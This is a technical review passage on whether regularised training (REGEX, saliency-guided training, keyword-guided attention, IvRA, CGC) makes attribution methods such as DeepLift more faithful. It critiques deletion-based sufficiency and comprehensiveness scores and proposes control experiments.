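Comprehensiveness rose from 56.7 to 68.2 in the same experiment, and sufficiency improved from 35.9 to 24.0. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* takes such changes as signs of more faithful explanations, but the scores come from different classifiers and were not normalised. The accuracy on altered questions is stronger evidence that guiding Integrated Gradients changed the classifier. This guidance did not lower accuracy on ordinary text, unlike the forced guidance in the sentiment study.

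## Regularising without marked evidence

Marked evidence is expensive to collect, and a loss that uses it trains the classifier on where the attribution scores should fall. The alternative is to train on labels alone and regularise the classifier so that it is less sensitive to small changes in its input or can predict from less of it. On hospital discharge summaries, this raised DeepLift's agreement with marked evidence by only about a point. Studies that judge attributions by deletion report far larger gains, but it is hard to tell how much of those gains comes from better attributions.

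### DeepLift before and after REGEX

The most direct test of DeepLift on text comes from a training method called REGEX. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) used it to train BERT classifiers on six sets of reviews. REGEX combines two smoothness terms with an explanation-guided term, which trains attention on Integrated Gradients scores. The main training did not use DeepLift.

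Higher is better on both of their deletion scores, which compare a fall in probability with the fall when the classifier receives no text:

normalised sufficiency = 1 − [p(x) − p(r alone)] / [p(x) − p(no text)]

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(x) − p(x without r)] / [p(x) − p(no text)]

In the four-sentence report, keeping only the mass-effect sentence costs 0.02 of the probability, removing it costs 0.04, and removing everything costs 0.88. That sentence would therefore score 0.98 for sufficiency and 0.05 for comprehensiveness. (Li and colleagues describe the baseline as a text with nothing erased, but this must be a slip, because the formula would then divide by zero.)

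The table gives each score for the ordinary classifier and then for the REGEX classifier, averaged over cut-offs from 1% to 50% of the tokens.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, DeepLift | Sufficiency, random ranking | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift | Comprehensiveness, random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.42 → 0.71 | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.52 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.36 → 0.80 | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.25 → 0.62 | 0.16 → 0.17 |
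| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.29 → 0.82 | 0.23 → 0.35 | 0.16 → 0.63 | 0.12 → 0.10 |
| Amazon, digital music | 0.31 → 0.66 | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.10 → 0.21 | 0.13 → 0.18 |
| Amazon, pantry | 0.19 → 0.82 | 0.25 → 0.55 | 0.15 → 0.52 | 0.20 → 0.15 |
| Amazon, musical instruments | 0.21 → 0.82 | 0.16 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.56 | 0.26 → 0.16 |

On the unregularised classifiers, DeepLift never beat a random ranking by more than 0.09, and on two of the Amazon datasets it did worse than random. This matches the result on the MRI reports, where DeepLift on the unregularised classifier found marked sentences no more often than chance. After REGEX training, DeepLift was well ahead of random on every dataset except digital music, where its comprehensiveness was only 0.03 above random.

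The random rankings also show that the raw gains overstate how much DeepLift's rankings improved. On the three Amazon datasets, sufficiency rose by 0.35 to 0.63 with DeepLift's top words and by 0.16 to 0.36 with random words. So about half of the gain there came from the classifier getting better at predicting from any small set of words.

SST's texts are single sentences, so results on SST can't show whether DeepLift finds the right sentence. The IMDB and Yelp reviews are longer, but Li and colleagues scored tokens there too. Pooling their DeepLift scores by sentence would make the experiment much more like the MRI work.

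Li and colleagues also tested each classifier on reviews from related datasets, without retraining it. DeepLift's sufficiency rose in every case. Its comprehensiveness fell in one, from 0.19 to 0.15, when a classifier trained on digital music reviews was tested on musical instrument reviews. A random ranking's score fell from 0.19 to 0.16 in the same case, so DeepLift was no better than chance before or after. Other attribution methods had larger drops. For the classifier trained on pantry products and tested on instruments, attention's comprehensiveness dropped from 0.40 to 0.13, while DeepLift's rose from 0.23 to 0.60.

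To find out which terms mattered, the researchers removed them in turn on SST.

| Training | Sufficiency, DeepLift | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Full REGEX | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Without the explanation-guided term | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Without both smoothness terms | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Without virtual adversarial training | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Without the gradient penalty | 0.32 | 0.28 |

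Most of the gain depends on the smoothness terms. Without them, the explanation-guided term did not change sufficiency and lowered comprehensiveness. The explanation-guided term may mainly help accuracy, because label F1 was 89.7 with full REGEX and 85.2 without that term, with a spread of 2.8 points between runs. The ordinary classifier had an F1 of 90.1.

The last two rows are puzzling because removing one smoothness term lowered sufficiency more than removing both. Li and colleagues suggest that the terms interact, the results vary, or the unfamiliar masked inputs distort the scores. With one dataset, it is hard to say more than that the combination worked and that neither smoothness term did much without the other.

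They also tried DeepLift instead of Integrated Gradients as the target for attention. This gave DeepLift no advantage in the test. In the closest comparison, its scores were 0.68 and 0.47, slightly lower than when Integrated Gradients was the target.

### Fewer words or truer scores?

Smoothness training may lead a classifier to rely on fewer words. Edin and colleagues showed with two linear models that relying on fewer words is enough to improve the deletion scores, even if the attributions are no more accurate.

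The normalisation in REGEX doesn't remove this effect. Both linear models output 1 with all their features and 0 with none, so the formula divides by 1 and leaves their comprehensiveness at 0.75 and 0.90. Only Edin and colleagues' normalisation, which uses each model's best and worst possible scores, resolves the objection.

Comparing the attributions with a random ranking can show whether the classifier now predicts from almost anything, but not whether the attributions have become more accurate. In either linear model, deleting features in random order gives an average comprehensiveness of 0.625. The exact attributions score 0.125 higher than this in the first model and 0.275 higher in the second, so the lead over random also grows when a model relies on fewer features.

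A better test is to compare DeepLift with another attribution method on the same classifier. If deleting the words that the second method ranks highest affects the prediction more, DeepLift missed a better ranking. The strongest alternative in the REGEX experiments was scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. The table shows how far each method's comprehensiveness exceeded that of a random ranking.

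| Dataset | DeepLift, ordinary | Scaled attention, ordinary | DeepLift, REGEX | Scaled attention, REGEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Yelp | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Digital music | −0.03 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Pantry | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Musical instruments | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

With REGEX, DeepLift nearly caught up with scaled attention on five of the six datasets. If REGEX had only made the classifiers rely on fewer words, the leads of both methods should have grown roughly in proportion. The narrower gap is therefore the study's best evidence that DeepLift's rankings themselves improved, but it is not conclusive, because scaled attention may be far from the best possible ranking and the training acted on attention. Computing the exact limits, or estimating them by beam search, would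 show how much of the gain comes from better rankings.

By contrast, the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients on musical instruments fell from 0.29 to 0.19, close to the random ranking's 0.16, even though the classifier's attention was trained to match its scores. The comprehensiveness of input-times-gradient fell almost identically. A general shift towards fewer words can't explain why one method's score rose and the others' fell on the same classifier.

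After REGEX, DeepLift's sufficiency on Yelp was 0.82 and input-times-gradient's was 0.53. This gap is also surprising, because Li and colleagues used Captum, and older versions of it apply plain gradients to much of a Transformer. The Rescale rule, the choice of reference or the way each token's numbers were pooled could each explain the gap. Someone who repeats the training with a different setup might not get the same gain.

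### A new classifier trained on the extracted words

Li and colleagues also ran a test that avoids deletion. They extracted the top-ranked words from every review, trained a new classifier on those words alone, and measured how well it predicted the labels. Because the new classifier trains on short extracts, they aren't unfamiliar to it. The extracts contained 2% of the words for IMDB, 10% for Yelp and 20% for the other datasets. These are the label F1 scores with DeepLift's words:

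| Trained on, tested on | Words from the ordinary classifier | Words from the REGEX classifier | Full text, ordinary classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST, SST | 84.4 | 87.3 | 90.1 |
| IMDB, IMDB | 87.2 | 87.6 | 91.1 |
| Yelp, Yelp | 93.6 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| SST, IMDB | 64.0 | 81.1 | 84.3 |
| Yelp, IMDB | 66.6 | 79.1 | 88.6 |

On IMDB, DeepLift's sufficiency more than doubled after REGEX training, but its top words became hardly more useful to a new classifier. The ordinary classifier's top words were already informative, so much of the rise in sufficiency must reflect how the REGEX classifier responds to such words alone. The gains were larger when the test reviews came from another source, which suggests that DeepLift had previously picked out many words that are informative in only one dataset.

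The objection about fewer words doesn't apply to the retraining test, but the test shows only that the extracted words help to predict the label, which isn't enough to establish faithfulness. In the invented hospital, a new classifier could learn equally well from the template phrase or from the midline shift, so we couldn't tell from the test which of them the first classifier had used.

The selected words can also reveal the first classifier's prediction to the new classifier. Suppose a review praises the acting and complains about the plot. If the first classifier predicts "positive", DeepLift may select "superb", and the new classifier will then predict "positive" too, even though its input leaves out the complaint. This could be why DeepLift's words gave a slightly higher F1 on Yelp than the full text.

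For the REGEX classifiers, input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients have identical F1 scores in all 18 combinations of training and test data, although the deletion scores show that the two methods ranked words differently. At least one set of F1 scores was probably copied by mistake.

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of REGEX without deletion, by comparing four copies of a classifier with different random starting values. They took the highest-scoring 25% of tokens from each copy and, for each pair of copies, divided the number of tokens in both selections by the number in either. Averaged over the six pairs, this overlap rose from 0.36 to 0.49 with REGEX. Two random selections would overlap by about 0.14. The overlap with a copy whose output layers were untrained stayed near 0.20, so the scores depended on what the classifiers had learned.

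These scores came from scaled attention, though, and REGEX trains attention directly, so they don't show whether DeepLift became more stable. Greater agreement also doesn't necessarily mean the attributions are more faithful, since two copies that use different words should have different attributions.

The clearest evidence that REGEX changed the classifier's behaviour comes from an attack on 400 IMDB reviews and does not rely on attributions. A program altered contractions and names, such as those of people and places, which should not affect whether a review is positive. These changes reversed 11.7% of the ordinary classifier's correct predictions and 3.2% of the REGEX classifier's. The REGEX classifier was less accurate than the ordinary one on the unaltered reviews (93% compared with 96%) but more accurate after the attack (90% compared with 85%).

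### Hiding weak words and promoting keywords

Saliency-guided training, which hides low-gradient words and trains the classifier to give the same output, also raised deletion scores. Ismail and colleagues tested it on text with an LSTM, in five runs per setting. Their main experiments include no DeepLift results for text, and the closest method they report is Integrated Gradients. On film reviews, the training raised Integrated Gradients' comprehensiveness from 0.265 to 0.306 and improved its sufficiency from 0.054 to 0.002 (on the usual scale, where lower is better). A random ranking scored 0.056 for comprehensiveness and 0.294 for sufficiency.

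The gains were much smaller on the other two tasks. On FEVER, comprehensiveness rose from 0.008 to 0.009. On e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, sufficiency improved from 0.461 to 0.419, but the top-ranked words still preserved the prediction less well than words picked at random, which scored 0.366. Ismail and colleagues suspect that the classifier is unreliable on very short extracts.

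They give only one set of random scores for each dataset, not one for each kind of training, so we can't tell how much a random ranking would also have gained. After REGEX, random words became much better at preserving predictions on some datasets, and a method that trains a classifier on texts with missing words could well have the same effect.

Ismail and colleagues themselves doubt that deletion tests are reliable unless the experimenter knows what a neutral replacement looks like. Handwritten digits have a neutral black background, but text has no equivalent. On the digits, the accuracy curve changed when they replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average pixel value instead of black, and it changed again when they retrained the classifier on the altered images.

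In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) trained a classifier's attention to be close to each word's score from TextRank, an algorithm that links nearby words in a text and ranks the best-connected ones highly. TextRank doesn't use the labels, so a word can score highly without being evidence for any of them.

They deleted words in order of attribution score, highest first, and recorded the share of the text they had removed when the predicted label changed. A lower share is better. They tested five datasets and four attribution methods, again without DeepLift, and the share was significantly lower for the retrained classifier than for the ordinary one in 19 of 20 comparisons. When they ranked words by attention on abstracts of clinical trials, the share fell from 25% to 14%. The exception was attention on news articles, where the share rose from 43% to 53%.

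The objection about fewer words applies fully to this measure. Suppose the label changes when the output falls below 0.5, and both linear models have exact attributions. The more even model's output is 0.6 after one deletion and 0.3 after two, so its label changes at the second deletion. The other model's label changes at the first, so its explanation appears better. Chrysostomou and Aletras also used this measure, on separate validation texts, to choose the weight of the keyword loss. The ordinary classifier had no setting they could tune this way.

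Their retraining results are more modest. New classifiers trained on the words with the highest attention did significantly better on two of the five datasets, with F1 rising from 0.83 to 0.87 on SST and from 0.48 to 0.53 on tweets. As a control, they repeated the training with a target that gave every word the same score. On both datasets, F1 then fell slightly below the level reached with the ordinary classifier's words, so pulling attention towards an arbitrary target isn't enough. But an even target flattens attention, which would make it worse at choosing words. Giving the TextRank scores to the wrong words would have been a fairer test of whether the keywords themselves mattered.

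### Training on the test

Xie and colleagues trained IvRA's attention-based explanations for high comprehensiveness or low sufficiency, then reported those same scores. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.323, compared with 0.115 for ordinary attention and 0.148 for Integrated Gradients. Sufficiency was 0.040, compared with 0.130 and 0.147 respectively. The gains were similar with Llama-2, whose seven billion parameters made it far larger than the other classifiers in these studies, though it was an old model by late 2026.

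These numbers show that the optimisation worked, but not that the explanations are more faithful than those of methods not trained for the test. Hsia and colleagues had already raised such scores without improving any explanation.

Training for sufficiency lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points on the three tasks, and training for comprehensiveness lowered it by 1.9 to 3.7. The larger drop makes sense if comprehensiveness training stops the classifier from using redundant evidence. Training for several criteria at once gave worse results on each one than training for that criterion alone.

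Xie and colleagues also compared the explanations with words that people had marked in film reviews. These marks were not used in training. The score is again the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one. It was 0.72 after training for sufficiency and 0.62 after training for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.68 for ordinary attention averaged over all layers. The margins on these scores are 0.03 to 0.04, so the improvement from sufficiency training is small. Comprehensiveness training, if anything, moved the explanation away from what people marked.

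### Results from 2026

Three studies from 2026 compare how regularisation affects behaviour, deletion scores and the neatness of attributions. None measures DeepLift on text. Two concern images, and the one on text uses SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. They added a loss, CGC, that rewards heat maps that move with the image, so flipping an image should flip its heat map. The heat maps come from Grad-CAM, which combines the network's internal image features according to their gradients. The training never uses radiologists' outlines of the tumours.

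The share of the heat map inside the tumour rose from 11.17 to 18.01%, while accuracy changed from 93.6 to 94.9%. Three deletion-type measures gave three different verdicts:

| Measure | Ordinary | CGC | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion: restore the top-ranked pixels first (high is good) | 0.73 | 0.78 | CGC |
| Deletion: remove the top-ranked pixels first (low is good) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Ordinary |
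| Removal of whole regions (high is good) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither |

The differences in insertion and deletion are no larger than the typical variation between the five groups of patients, and the researchers used only one random seed. So the study doesn't establish that faithfulness got worse on one measure and better on another. It shows a clear gain in agreement with the tumour outlines, which a radiologist would have seen in the heat maps, but no clear gain in faithfulness.

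The dataset helps explain the gap. Earlier work had shown that a classifier can predict the type of tumour from parts of these images outside the tumour, partly because the images show different slices of the head. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary network was right about 95% of the time with only 3% of the heat map inside the tumour, and the heat map may have accurately shown what the network was using.

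Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, report gains in both neatness and faithfulness. They argue that CGC uses the wrong kind of attribution. Their own method searches for the image regions that best support a prediction, adding one region at a time, and then trains the network to choose the corresponding regions in the same order after the image has been flipped, rotated or otherwise transformed. On a 100-class set of photographs, insertion rose from 0.45 to 0.68 and deletion fell from 0.14 to 0.05. The area needed to support a prediction shrank from 55% of the image to 31%. (Elsewhere the paper gives this last figure as 24% or 37% for what appears to be the same network.)

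They also trained a network with CGC, and both measures got worse, with insertion falling to 0.41 and deletion rising to 0.31. This version of CGC used a different heat map, so it isn't an exact repeat of the MRI experiment, but the result doesn't support the idea that stable heat maps are faithful.

Their gains have the same weakness as IvRA's. The insertion and deletion measures are the same scores that the training rewards, computed by the same search. An independent gradient-based heat map pointed to the labelled object in 86.4% of test images on one network, down from 86.6%, and in 55.9% on a larger one, up from 49.1%. On transformed images, accuracy rose by an average of 0.55 and 0.33 points on two other networks. These accuracy gains are small, but they are changes in the networks' behaviour and don't depend on any attribution.

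Regularisation can also make the scores look worse. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a BERT model for legal text, to predict which human rights articles a case involves. They added a loss intended to make the classifier fairer by pushing apart its vectors for words with opposite meanings. They chose words connected with warmth and competence, two dimensions psychologists use to describe stereotypes.

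Fairness didn't improve and label F1 changed little, but SHAP's sufficiency worsened in all five seeds. When the classifier saw only the top 5% of tokens, the average change in probability was 0.128 before regularisation and 0.170 after it (lower is better). Sufficiency also worsened for Integrated Gradients, while comprehensiveness hardly changed. In a single-seed comparison of regularisation strengths, sufficiency was worst at the strongest setting.

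There are reasons to doubt that this reflects less accurate attributions. For the ordinary classifier, sufficiency was 0.129 with the top 1% of tokens and 0.128 with the top 10%. Keeping ten times as many tokens barely changed the score, which suggests that it mostly reflects how the classifier responds to a nearly blank document. The SHAP scores were also rough, because the researchers used only 128 altered copies of each text to score up to 512 tokens. They give no results for a random ranking.

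In their most useful experiment, a control, they kept the same words but paired them at random, so the loss no longer had anything to do with opposites. Sufficiency worsened almost as much, from 0.123 to 0.162 at the 5% cut-off. An arbitrary penalty can therefore shift a deletion score consistently across seeds without changing the labels much. REGEX has no comparable control. One could train its attention towards Integrated Gradients scores shuffled among the words of each review and, in a separate run, replace its worst-case noise with random noise of the same size. If DeepLift's scores rose nearly as much under both, the gains would owe little to the design of REGEX.
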